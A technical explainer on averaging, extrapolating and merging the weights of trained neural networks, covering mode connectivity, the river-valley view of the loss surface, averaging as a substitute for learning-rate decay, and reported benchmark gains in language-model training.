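# Capability gains from averaging, extrapolating and merging the weights of trained models

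## What a model's weights are and what can be done to them after training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights (many papers call them parameters). A language model, which takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, typically has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good. After training, the developer has a file of weights and can do further arithmetic on them, such as averaging them with another model's weights. The result is a new model that sometimes performs better than any of the models that went into it.

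A weight operation is arithmetic on saved weights that yields a new model without gradient training. Checkpoint averaging takes a weighted mean of copies saved during one training run. Extrapolation moves the weights further in the direction training has already moved them. Merging combines models fine-tuned separately from the same starting model. Many papers also call checkpoint averaging "merging", so a paper's title is a poor guide to which operation it studies.

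### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is a single number that falls as the model improves. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. At each step the training program takes a small random batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss on that batch would rise if the weight grew. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

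$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each training step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48. Since each batch is only a sample of the data, the gradient is a noisy estimate, and a large learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating around good values. Developers therefore usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which is called learning-rate decay or annealing. ByteDance's Seed team, in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), used a common schedule with a short warm-up, a long stretch at a constant rate and a final decay. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at one moment.

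A language model is trained in several stages. Pre-training, by far the largest, teaches it to predict text by training on trillions of words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, as with mathematics or code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so many different models can be trained from the same pre-trained model.

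### One formula for the three operations

Write $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ for the saved sets of weights. Every weight operation treated here has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2 + \dots + c_N\theta_N, \qquad c_1 + \dots + c_N = 1.$$

The coefficients $c_i$ add up to 1 so that combining identical models gives the same model back. To average ten checkpoints equally, as the ByteDance team did in most of its experiments, one sets each coefficient to 0.1. The formula applies to each position in the file separately, so the models must have the same architecture.

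| Operation | Saved values of one weight | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint averaging | 0.50, 0.58, 0.48 and 0.56, from one run | 0.25 × each, added up | 0.53 |
| Extrapolation | 0.40 earlier, 0.50 later | 1.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Merging | 0.62 and 0.46, from two fine-tunings of a base at 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.46 | 0.54 |

With coefficients between 0 and 1, the new value lies within the range of the old ones, but a negative coefficient can put it outside that range. In the extrapolation row, training moved the weight from 0.40 to 0.50, and the calculation adds half of that change again, giving 0.55. No checkpoint of the run had that value, so there is less reason to trust it before testing.

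Merging can also involve a negative coefficient. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from. To merge $k$ fine-tuned models, they add the task vectors, multiply the sum by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and add the result to the base. The merged model is then a weighted sum in which each fine-tuned model has the coefficient $\lambda$ and the base has $1 - k\lambda$. In the example, the two task vectors are 0.12 and −0.04. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the base has a coefficient of 0.2 and the merged weight is 0.532. With $\lambda = 1$, the base's coefficient is −1 and the merged weight is 0.58.

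Subtracting a task vector also works, and moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

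### Early history

Averaging predates modern neural networks, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. In the classic result, from 1992, Polyak and Juditsky proved that the average of all the points a noisy training procedure visits approaches the best solution with the smallest spread attainable in the long run. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, notes that this holds even when the individual steps are relatively large. The proof assumes a single best solution, but a neural network has many, so the theorem gives a reason to try averaging in deep learning but doesn't guarantee that it will work. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, applied the idea to image classifiers and called it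 stochastic weight averaging. They kept the learning rate constant or cycled it up and down, averaged the checkpoints equally, and gained 0.8 percentage points on the ImageNet benchmark with ResNet-50, a standard image network, after ten passes over the data. Two papers in 2022 then combined models from several training runs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged models fine-tuned with different settings and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.78% for the best single model in the same search. Task arithmetic, published that December, extended the method to models fine-tuned for different tasks.

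### Why the midpoint of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two working models does not guarantee a working model. For example, suppose a small network takes a number $x$ and has two hidden units. The first outputs $\max(0, x)$, the second outputs $\max(0, -x)$, and the network subtracts the second from the first, so its output is always $x$. Its hidden weights are 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. Swapping the order of the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still $x$. Averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

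The hidden units of a large network can also be reordered without changing the function it computes. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $(n!)^L$ such orderings (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). Two networks trained from different random starting weights are unlikely to end up with the same ordering, so averaging their weights tends to mix units with unrelated roles.

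This problem often doesn't arise for models with a shared training history, because many such pairs have a property called linear mode connectivity, where "mode" means a trained solution. To test for it, researchers draw a straight line between two sets of weights and measure the network's error at many points along it. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected, and the model at their midpoint performs about as well as they do.

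Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from identical random weights, giving each member of a pair the data in a different order. For every network except the smallest, error at weights between those of the trained pair rose to the level of random guessing, so starting from identical weights was not enough to keep the pair connected. They then trained one network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each on differently ordered data. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, were connected if they split after 3% of training, and copies of the larger ResNet-50 were connected if they split after 20%. To test whether late splits helped only by leaving the copies less time to drift apart, the researchers gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from before.

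Fine-tuning starts from a finished pre-trained model. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two fine-tunings of one pre-trained image network, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights on the same task. The fine-tuned pair was also much closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between them was 193, compared with 815 for the pair trained from scratch.

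Distance matters because of a standard bound that Song and Zheng apply to merging:

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $K$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. The worst-case penalty for averaging grows with the square of the distance, so for the same $K$ it is about 18 times larger for the pair trained from scratch. Distance is probably not the whole explanation. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues measured only a modest difference in distance, 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the pair trained from scratch. The pre-trained starting point also determines which unit performs which function, and fine-tuning mostly preserves that arrangement.

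The midpoint between the weights of two checkpoints from a single training run can have a lower loss than either checkpoint. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Extra-Merge* for neighbouring checkpoints, 500 steps apart, from a late stage of training GPT-2 Small (124 million weights). They attribute it to the weights bouncing between the steep walls of a valley in the loss surface, which puts the midpoint nearer the floor. This is also why averaging may substitute for learning-rate decay.

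Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model do not always end up in the same low-loss region. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, on language tasks, they fell into a small set of separate regions. The paper also checked whether the models' units were ordered differently and found that they already lined up, so mismatched ordering probably did not cause the separation.

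Researchers can sometimes connect networks that share no training history if they first rearrange one of them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the hidden units of one ResNet to match another and removed the barrier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow more kinds of rearrangement, including rotations of their internal coordinates. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these and reported near-zero barriers for language models with 160 million weights and small barriers for models with billions. Their method has to train the rearrangement by gradient descent, so it is no longer plain arithmetic on saved files. In practice, researchers can still expect a low-loss straight line in the two situations that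 *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists, which are when the models share the early part of their training and when someone has aligned them first.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An older way to combine models is the ensemble, which runs every model on the same input and averages their outputs. It does not depend on linear mode connectivity. In the two-unit example, both networks output $x$, so the mean of their outputs is also $x$, while the network with averaged weights outputs 0. However, running an ensemble of $k$ models takes $k$ times as much computation as running one model with their averaged weights.

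Wortsman and colleagues compared averaging models' weights with combining their outputs in an ensemble, using 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. The best single version scored 80.38% on ImageNet. Averaging all 72 sets of weights gave 79.97%, because some of the models were poor. A "greedy soup", which adds models to the average from best to worst and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, scored 81.03%. The plain ensemble scored 81.19%, and an ensemble built greedily scored 81.90%. On five test sets of unusual or altered images, the best single model averaged 47.83%, the greedy ensemble 49.44%, the greedy soup 50.75% and the weight average of all 72 models 51.45%. The greedy soup achieved less than half of the greedy ensemble's gain over the best single model on ImageNet but beat that ensemble on the unusual images, and it needs only as much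 computation to run as one model.

### What the arithmetic costs

The unit for such comparisons is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Averaging ten checkpoints takes about 20 FLOP per weight (ten multiplications and about ten additions). Running the model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about six, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model.

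| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten checkpoints | 20 × 8 billion weights | $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Testing five candidate averages on 10 million tokens each | 2 × 8 billion weights × 50 million tokens | $8 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 8 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |

Averaging the ten models takes as much compute as running them as an ensemble on a single token. Testing takes five million times as much, so nearly all the compute in a weight operation goes to finding which coefficients work. Testing still takes only about a millionth of the training compute. In practice, the averaging step mostly consists of reading files, and ten checkpoints of this model occupy 160 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

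These figures exclude the compute used to train the input models. Ten checkpoints from one run require no training beyond that run. Separately fine-tuned models each need their own training run, and the CLIP experiment used 72 of them, although developers who search for good settings often train such models anyway and discard all but one. How much of this earlier compute to count toward the final model is an accounting question, and it becomes a legal one where a law sets its thresholds in training compute.

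## How to average checkpoints from one training run

Averaging the checkpoints of a run takes four steps.

1. Save a checkpoint at a fixed interval during training, for example every 25 billion tokens.
2. Choose a window, meaning the stretch of training that the average will cover, and a coefficient for each checkpoint in it.
3. Multiply each checkpoint by its coefficient and add up the results.
4. Compare the averaged model with the latest single checkpoint on a development set, which is data that plays no part in the final reported result.

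The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averaged the last six checkpoints of the A.X K2 language model as the final step of pre-training. Consecutive checkpoints were 25 training steps apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens, so the six spanned roughly 8 billion tokens. The averaging covered every weight in the network, and the result became the released base model.

Averaging can also run alongside training. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, and a separate process computes a new average each time the training program saves a checkpoint. Training always continues from the latest unaveraged weights. Keeping every checkpoint lets the developer try many windows and coefficients on the same run, but it takes up disk space. Once a good combination is known, keeping only the most recent few checkpoints is enough,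 and Tian and colleagues found that twelve gave strong results.

### The river-valley picture

Most explanations of why this works start from a conjecture in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) that the loss surface of a language model resembles a deep valley with a river at the bottom. The surface slopes gently downhill along the river and rises steeply in every other direction. A large learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream, but noise in the gradients also bounces them between the valley walls.

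The loss then has two parts, one for the position along the river and one for the height above it. At a constant learning rate, the height part stays large and hides much of the progress downstream. When the developer lowers the learning rate, the weights bounce less and settle near the river, and the loss drops sharply. This matches the loss curves of real runs, which fall slowly for most of training and then steeply during the final decay.

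Wen and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of checkpoints. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, as it would on a line from one wall of a valley to the other, but fell smoothly between two checkpoints from the decay phase. Zhou and colleagues found the same dip between neighbouring checkpoints of GPT-2 Small. When they measured between neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints, the loss fell steadily from one average to the next, as one would expect if averaging had removed most of the bouncing.

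Wen and colleagues suggest that the surface has this shape because some words are more predictable than others. "The capital of France is" has almost only one sensible continuation, while "She walked into the" has many. They propose that learning the predictable words moves the model along the river and that the uncertain words create the steep walls. A toy model that predicts each word from the previous one did produce this kind of valley. The picture is still a conjecture for networks with billions of weights, and a single river direction is surely a simplification.

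### How averaging lowers the loss

Averaging checkpoints cancels bounces to opposite sides of the valley. For example, suppose the excess loss in one direction across the valley is $50y^2$, where $y$ is the position relative to the floor. A checkpoint at $y = 0.02$ or $y = -0.02$ has an excess loss of 0.02. If we average ten such checkpoints, each independently and equally likely to be on either side, the expected square of their mean position is $0.0004/10 = 0.00004$, so the expected excess loss of the average is 0.002.

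The tenfold reduction holds only if the walls are quadratic, the bounces are centred on the floor, the checkpoints are independent, and the river runs straight through the window. The example also leaves out any movement along the river.

Zhou and colleagues proved a version of this result that allows for some dependence between checkpoints. Let $D$ be the distance from the river. For $N$ equally weighted checkpoints,

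$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{average}}^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{single}}^2\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of a displacement that remains when the next checkpoint is saved, measured in the direction where displacements fade most slowly. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and the squared distance falls to about $1/N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bracket equals 3, so the theorem only guarantees that ten checkpoints reduce an excess loss of 0.02 to 0.006. The proof assumes quadratic walls, a constant learning rate and independent noise at each step.

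This helps explain an older finding by Sanyal and colleagues, summarised in *Trajectory Soup* (2026), that averaging gained more when the learning rate was high and the checkpoints were well spaced. A high learning rate causes larger bounces, which leave more excess loss to remove, and wide spacing makes the bounces more nearly independent.

ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* gives a related argument. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and averaging helps most when the checkpoints deviate from the minimum in opposing directions. On a surface that curves upward everywhere, the averaged model always has a lower loss than the mean loss of its checkpoints, so beating that mean is a weak test. Developers care about beating the latest checkpoint, which is harder. The argument also explains why averaging gains little after the learning rate has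 decayed, because by then the checkpoints are already close together near the minimum.

### The cost of reaching back

An equal average of ten checkpoints lies at the middle of the stretch of river they cover, four and a half intervals behind the latest one. Let $E$ be the excess loss of a single checkpoint due to its height on the walls, and let $r$ be the amount by which the loss along the river falls in each interval. Compared with a point on the river level with the latest checkpoint, the average has an excess loss of roughly

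$$\frac{E}{N} + \frac{r(N-1)}{2}.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so their sum is smallest at about $N = \sqrt{2E/r}$. With $E = 0.02$ and $r = 0.0004$, averaging ten checkpoints is best and gives an excess loss of 0.0038. Averaging forty would give 0.0083, still well below the 0.02 of the latest checkpoint alone.

Early in training the loss falls much faster. With $r = 0.01$, averaging ten checkpoints gives an excess loss of 0.047, more than twice that of the latest checkpoint alone. Averaging only two is then best. In real training the river also bends, and the midpoint between two places on a bend lies partway up a wall, so averaging over a wide window can raise the loss more than this formula suggests.

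### Averaging as a form of learning-rate decay

Both averaging and learning-rate decay bring the weights closer to the river. Tian and colleagues showed that the two are related algebraically. Take five checkpoints, $\theta_0$ to $\theta_4$, and let $d_1$ be the change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, $d_2$ the next change, and so on. Then

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + d_1, \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_0 + d_1 + d_2,$$

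and each later checkpoint adds one more update. Four of the five checkpoints contain $d_1$, three contain $d_2$, two contain $d_3$ and only the last contains $d_4$. Their equal average is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_0 + 0.8\,d_1 + 0.6\,d_2 + 0.4\,d_3 + 0.2\,d_4.$$

For example, if one weight takes the values 1.00, 1.10, 1.06, 1.16 and 1.12, its updates are 0.10, −0.04, 0.10 and −0.04. The mean of the five values is 1.088, which equals $1.00 + 0.080 - 0.024 + 0.040 - 0.008$.

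The scales 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 decrease linearly, as they would under a linear learning-rate decay. They add up to 2, so the average includes the equivalent of two full updates out of four. A real linear decay would lose the same amount of progress along the river.

Other coefficients imitate other schedules. If checkpoint $j$ has the coefficient $c_j$, the scale on update $i$ is the total coefficient of all the checkpoints that contain it:

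$$w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k.$$

Tian and colleagues also run this backwards. To imitate a schedule with scales $w_1, \dots, w_k$, set

$$c_0 = 1 - w_1, \qquad c_j = w_j - w_{j+1} \ \text{ for } 1 \le j < k, \qquad c_k = w_k.$$

This method gives valid averaging coefficients for any decay schedule that starts at or below 1, never rises and never goes below zero. A developer can therefore train at a constant learning rate without fixing an end date, then try different decay schedules afterwards by averaging the checkpoints. Tian and colleagues report slightly better benchmark scores from averaging than from actually decaying the learning rate.

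They also found that averaging checkpoints from within a decay phase did not improve on the decay alone, and that a decay started from an averaged model ended no better than one started from an ordinary checkpoint. This would make sense if averaging and decay both work by removing the bounces, since the first would leave few for the second to remove.

### Why the match with real decay is approximate

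The algebra above is exact for any list of checkpoints, whatever optimiser produced them. But averaging only rescales updates that have already happened. A run with a decaying learning rate would have visited different weights and so computed different gradients.

For example, let $y$ again be the distance from the valley floor, and suppose each full update takes $y$ to $-0.8y$, so it overshoots the floor and ends slightly closer to it. Starting from 1, the checkpoints are 1, −0.8 and 0.64, and the recorded updates are −1.8 and +1.44. Averaging the three checkpoints equally scales these updates by 2/3 and 1/3, which gives $1 - 1.2 + 0.48 = 0.28$, less than half the last checkpoint's distance from the floor.

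Real decay applies the same scales during training. The first update takes the weight from 1 to −0.2. A full second update would add only 0.36, because the weight is already close to the minimum, and one third of that takes it to −0.08. Real decay therefore ends 0.08 from the minimum, compared with 0.28 for the average and 0.64 for the last checkpoint. Since the loss is quadratic, the average has about twelve times as much excess loss as real decay, but still much less than the last checkpoint.

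The gap between checkpoints adds another approximation. Tian and colleagues used checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, or about 1,500 training steps at their batch size. All the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints receive the same scale, so the imitated schedule falls in stages rather than smoothly. Their averaged model scored higher on benchmarks than the model with real decay, but its language-modelling loss was worse, at 0.697 compared with 0.675. They interpret this as a sign of better generalisation, but it could also happen if averaging had left some of the bouncing in place.

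### Correcting the coefficients

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, looked for the coefficients that would best reproduce a decay carried out step by step. For three checkpoints, they changed the coefficients from 1/3 each to 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9.

We can derive these numbers by treating the coefficients as probabilities and picking one checkpoint at random. Under equal weights, the chosen checkpoint contains the first update with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Any checkpoint with the second update also has the first, so it contains both with probability 1/3. In a step-by-step decay, the effect of the first update on the second is scaled by both factors, which gives $2/3 \times 1/3 = 2/9$. Equal averaging therefore gives this interaction too much weight.

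Wang and colleagues fix this by making the two events independent. Toss one coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 and another that lands heads with probability 1/3, and count the heads:

| Number of heads | Calculation | Checkpoint | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 × 2/3 | oldest | 2/9 |
| 1 | 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 | middle | 5/9 |
| 2 | 2/3 × 1/3 | newest | 2/9 |

In the bouncing example, the new coefficients give $2/9 - (5/9 \times 0.8) + (2/9 \times 0.64) = -0.08$, the same value that real decay reached. For longer windows, the rule uses one coin per update, and the probability of heads is the update's scale. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule reproduces step-by-step decay exactly for plain gradient descent on any quadratic loss, and that no other fixed set of coefficients does so.

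Real loss surfaces are not exactly quadratic, and the paper proves that on such surfaces the saved checkpoints do not always determine where a decaying run would end, even if the loss and gradient at each checkpoint are known. Wang and colleagues construct two surfaces that produce the same checkpoints, losses and gradients but different endpoints for a decaying run. They start with one surface and add a small bump whose height and slope are zero along the path of the constant-rate run. The bump therefore has no effect on that run, but it affects a decaying run, which leaves the path.

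Any method that uses only the checkpoints, whether or not it takes a weighted average, must return the same answer for both surfaces, so it must be wrong on at least one. For small steps, the unavoidable worst-case error shrinks with the cube of the step size, so halving the step cuts it about eightfold. The corrected coefficients achieve this rate, while the error of ordinary averaging generally shrinks only with the square.

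The limit holds even for smooth, bowl-shaped losses without noise, so more complicated loss surfaces do not remove it. The guarantee for the corrected coefficients is harder to extend to language models, which usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step using a record of past gradients, and whose saved checkpoints can be thousands of noisy steps apart. Wang and colleagues call using their coefficients in that setting a heuristic. Even a close imitation of decay may not give the best benchmark score.

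### Choosing the window, the interval and the number of checkpoints

The window is the interval times one less than the number of checkpoints. An experiment that adds checkpoints at a fixed interval also lengthens the window, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a change.

Tian and colleagues varied both. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token (here 1.4 billion of 16.3 billion). The model had already been trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and they trained it on another 400 billion at a constant learning rate. Longer windows tended to give better results, with diminishing returns, and they concluded that window length mattered more than the interval or the number of checkpoints.

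They then divided 80 billion tokens of training into equal intervals and averaged the checkpoints saved at the end of each interval, varying only the length of the intervals:

| Interval | Checkpoints averaged | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 16 | 63.63 |
| 10 billion tokens | 8 | 63.78 |
| 20 billion tokens | 4 | 63.36 |
| 40 billion tokens | 2 | 62.77 |

Four checkpoints did almost as well as sixteen. The $1/N$ rule predicts this, since averaging two independent checkpoints removes half of the excess loss, four removes three quarters and eight removes seven eighths. The window from the oldest checkpoint to the newest also shrinks, from 75 billion tokens with sixteen checkpoints to 40 billion with two, which may explain part of the lower score in the last row. Tian and colleagues also list a single checkpoint at 60.33, but its language score is about 15 points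 below all the others, probably because the tests were different. In the other four categories, using two checkpoints instead of one raised scores by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

The ByteDance team ran its main comparison on a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active. It averaged 3, 6, 10 or 15 checkpoints, spaced 8 billion tokens apart. At the end of training, the model averaged from 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than the one averaged from 3. But the 15 checkpoints also spanned 112 billion tokens of training rather than 16 billion, so the gain may not come entirely from using more checkpoints. The team chose 10 as a compromise between compute and performance.

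It also found that larger models needed wider intervals:

| Total weights | Active weights | Best interval | Window with ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.7 billion | 4 billion tokens | 36 billion tokens |
| 13 billion | 1.3 billion | 8 billion tokens | 72 billion tokens |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | about 80 billion tokens | about 720 billion tokens |

The team links this to the larger batches used to train larger models. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same number of tokens, so the weights need more tokens to move as far. Three model sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an interval measured in tokens may not carry over from a small model to a large one.

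In some settings the interval between checkpoints hardly matters. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) studies models that have finished their main pre-training and are learning to handle longer texts, always averaging four checkpoints. After 20 units of training, the narrowest window used the checkpoints at 17, 18, 19 and 20 units, and the widest used those at 5, 10, 15 and 20. The wider windows gave a perplexity 0.008 to 0.012 lower on long texts, a small difference compared with the benefit of averaging at all.

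Averaging over a very wide window can still ruin a model. Wang and colleagues took 40 checkpoints from the constant-rate phase of OpenEuroLLM-Prelude, a public model with 9 billion weights. The checkpoints spanned 1.56 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the training steps up to that point. Their equal average mostly failed at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It repeated itself in 83% of its answers, and only 14% contained the standard marker for a final answer. With the corrected coefficients, the average of the same checkpoints repeated itself in 5% of its answers, and 91% contained the marker. The damage was smaller for SmolLM3, a public model with 3 billion weights. With 15 checkpoints spanning 1.4 trillion tokens, the equal average solved 33.4% of the problems and the corrected average solved 43.4%.

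The corrected rule's improvement seems more likely to come from the narrower spread of its coefficients than from imitating decay more exactly. The rule concentrates the coefficients near the middle of the window, with about 95% of the total on the central ten of the 40 checkpoints, so in effect it uses a much shorter window. Wang and colleagues tested another bell-shaped set of coefficients with the same centre and spread but without the exact match to quadratic decay. It scored slightly higher than the corrected rule, by 0.3 points on SmolLM3 and 0.7 on Prelude. Spread cannot be the only thing that matters, because in other comparisons two sets of coefficients with the same centre and spread had scores that differed by as much as 15 points.

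A simpler precaution is to average only partially. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests this on five runs of a small model, with 4, 8 or 16 checkpoints at three spacings. Partial averaging beat the final checkpoint in all nine combinations. Full equal averaging was 0.0007 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error) better than the final checkpoint with eight checkpoints at the middle spacing, but 0.0052 worse with sixteen at the widest spacing.

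### Why averaging too early does harm

The ByteDance team saw the same problem early in training. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the latest checkpoint. With 16-billion-token spacing, ten checkpoints reach back to the 60-billion-token mark, when the model had seen less than a third of those 204 billion tokens. With 32-billion-token spacing, the team had only six usable checkpoints, the oldest from 44 billion tokens. Adding more checkpoints at a fixed spacing also lowered scores at this stage, because it brought in older checkpoints.

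In the river-valley picture, the weights are still moving quickly downstream, so averaging in an old checkpoint raises the loss more by pulling the average back upstream than it lowers it by cancelling bounces across the valley. As training went on, the gaps between the different intervals narrowed. For a new run, it is sensible to start with a short window near the latest checkpoint and lengthen it only while the development-set score improves.

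### Equal or unequal coefficients

Giving recent checkpoints more weight reduces the lag along the river but cancels less of the bouncing. Suppose ten checkpoints have coefficients proportional to 1, 2, ..., 10, from oldest to newest. Their average lies three intervals behind the latest checkpoint, compared with four and a half for equal coefficients. If the bounces are independent, the remaining excess loss from the walls is the sum of the squared coefficients times $E$, which is $0.127E$ instead of $0.1E$. This weighting helps early in training, when lag adds a lot to the loss, and makes little difference later.

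The ByteDance results fit this. At 204 billion tokens, linearly rising coefficients gave the best average, but in the later stages the choice of coefficients hardly mattered. The team used equal coefficients for most of its work because they were simple and stable.

It also tested the exponential moving average, which updates a running average by mixing in a fraction $\alpha$ of each new checkpoint. This method usually favours recent checkpoints, but over a short window the oldest one can get the largest coefficient. Under the team's formula, with ten checkpoints and $\alpha = 0.1$, the oldest has a coefficient of 0.39 and the newest 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the coefficients are 0.13 and 0.20. This may be why $\alpha = 0.2$ did better early in training. Zhou and colleagues tried the same two values on GPT-2 Small, and equal averaging gave a lower loss than either.

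Tian and colleagues compared equal coefficients with an exponential moving average and with coefficients that imitate "1-sqrt" learning-rate decay, a schedule that falls steeply at first and then levels off. They chose the 1-sqrt schedule because it had worked best among the real decays they tried. Mean benchmark scores were 63.01 for the exponential average, 63.95 for equal coefficients and 64.06 for the 1-sqrt coefficients. The 0.11-point difference between the last two is too small to support a preference.

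The 1-sqrt coefficients favour old checkpoints. For five checkpoints, scaling the four updates by $1 - \sqrt{i/5}$ gives coefficients of 0.447, 0.185, 0.142, 0.120 and 0.106, from oldest to newest. The learning rate drops steeply early on, so most of the updates contribute little and the result stays close to the oldest checkpoint. Yet the *A.X K2 Technical Report* says its 1-sqrt weighting gives more weight to recent checkpoints, the opposite of what the formula of Tian and colleagues does. Either the A.X K2 developers used a different formula under the same name or the description is mistaken, so anyone copying the recipe would need the actual coefficients.

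## What checkpoint averaging has gained in language-model training

How much checkpoint averaging gains depends mostly on the baseline. An average easily beats a checkpoint taken at a high learning rate, because that checkpoint's weights still contain the noise that learning-rate decay would remove. A model that has finished its decay is harder to beat, and is also the model the developer would otherwise have released.

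### Against an undecayed checkpoint

The largest reported gains come from this comparison. For ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, the researchers trained models of many sizes at a constant learning rate and tested them before and after averaging. They give these figures for HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems:

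| Model | Test | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion active | HumanEval | 31.1 | 36.6 |
| 100 billion weights, 10 billion active | HumanEval | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion weights, all active | HumanEval | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| 70 billion weights, all active | GSM8K | 85.9 | 91.3 |

After averaging, the smallest model solved nine more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and each of the larger models solved twelve more. Averaging also removed more than a third of the errors on GSM8K. This result is more reliable because GSM8K has over a thousand problems.

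For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team averaged ten checkpoints spaced 40 billion tokens apart. Overall, the gains did not shrink as models grew, but larger models improved less on some tests, including BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The team suspects that the larger models' BBH scores were already close to the maximum.

These figures are examples the team chose, and a typical gain is probably smaller. Tian and colleagues instead report means over whole categories of tests. In their experiment on the interval between checkpoints, an average of eight checkpoints beat a single undecayed checkpoint by 1.8 points on general knowledge, 2.2 on professional knowledge, 2.7 on code and 2.9 on mathematics. A developer who already plans to decay the learning rate should not expect to add these points to the final score.

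### Against a decayed run

For a fairer test, researchers start two runs from the same checkpoint, lower the learning rate in one, and keep it constant in the other and average that run's checkpoints. The ByteDance team did this with its 13-billion-parameter model after 1.4 trillion tokens, training each branch on another 250 billion tokens. Early on, the averaged model scored well above both the decaying run and the constant-rate run. Later it scored about the same as the decayed model.

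The early lead is unsurprising because the decaying run's learning rate was still high at that point, so its bouncing had not yet decreased much. The team concludes that averaging can match a decayed model at any point in training, which is a broad claim to base on one fork of one model.

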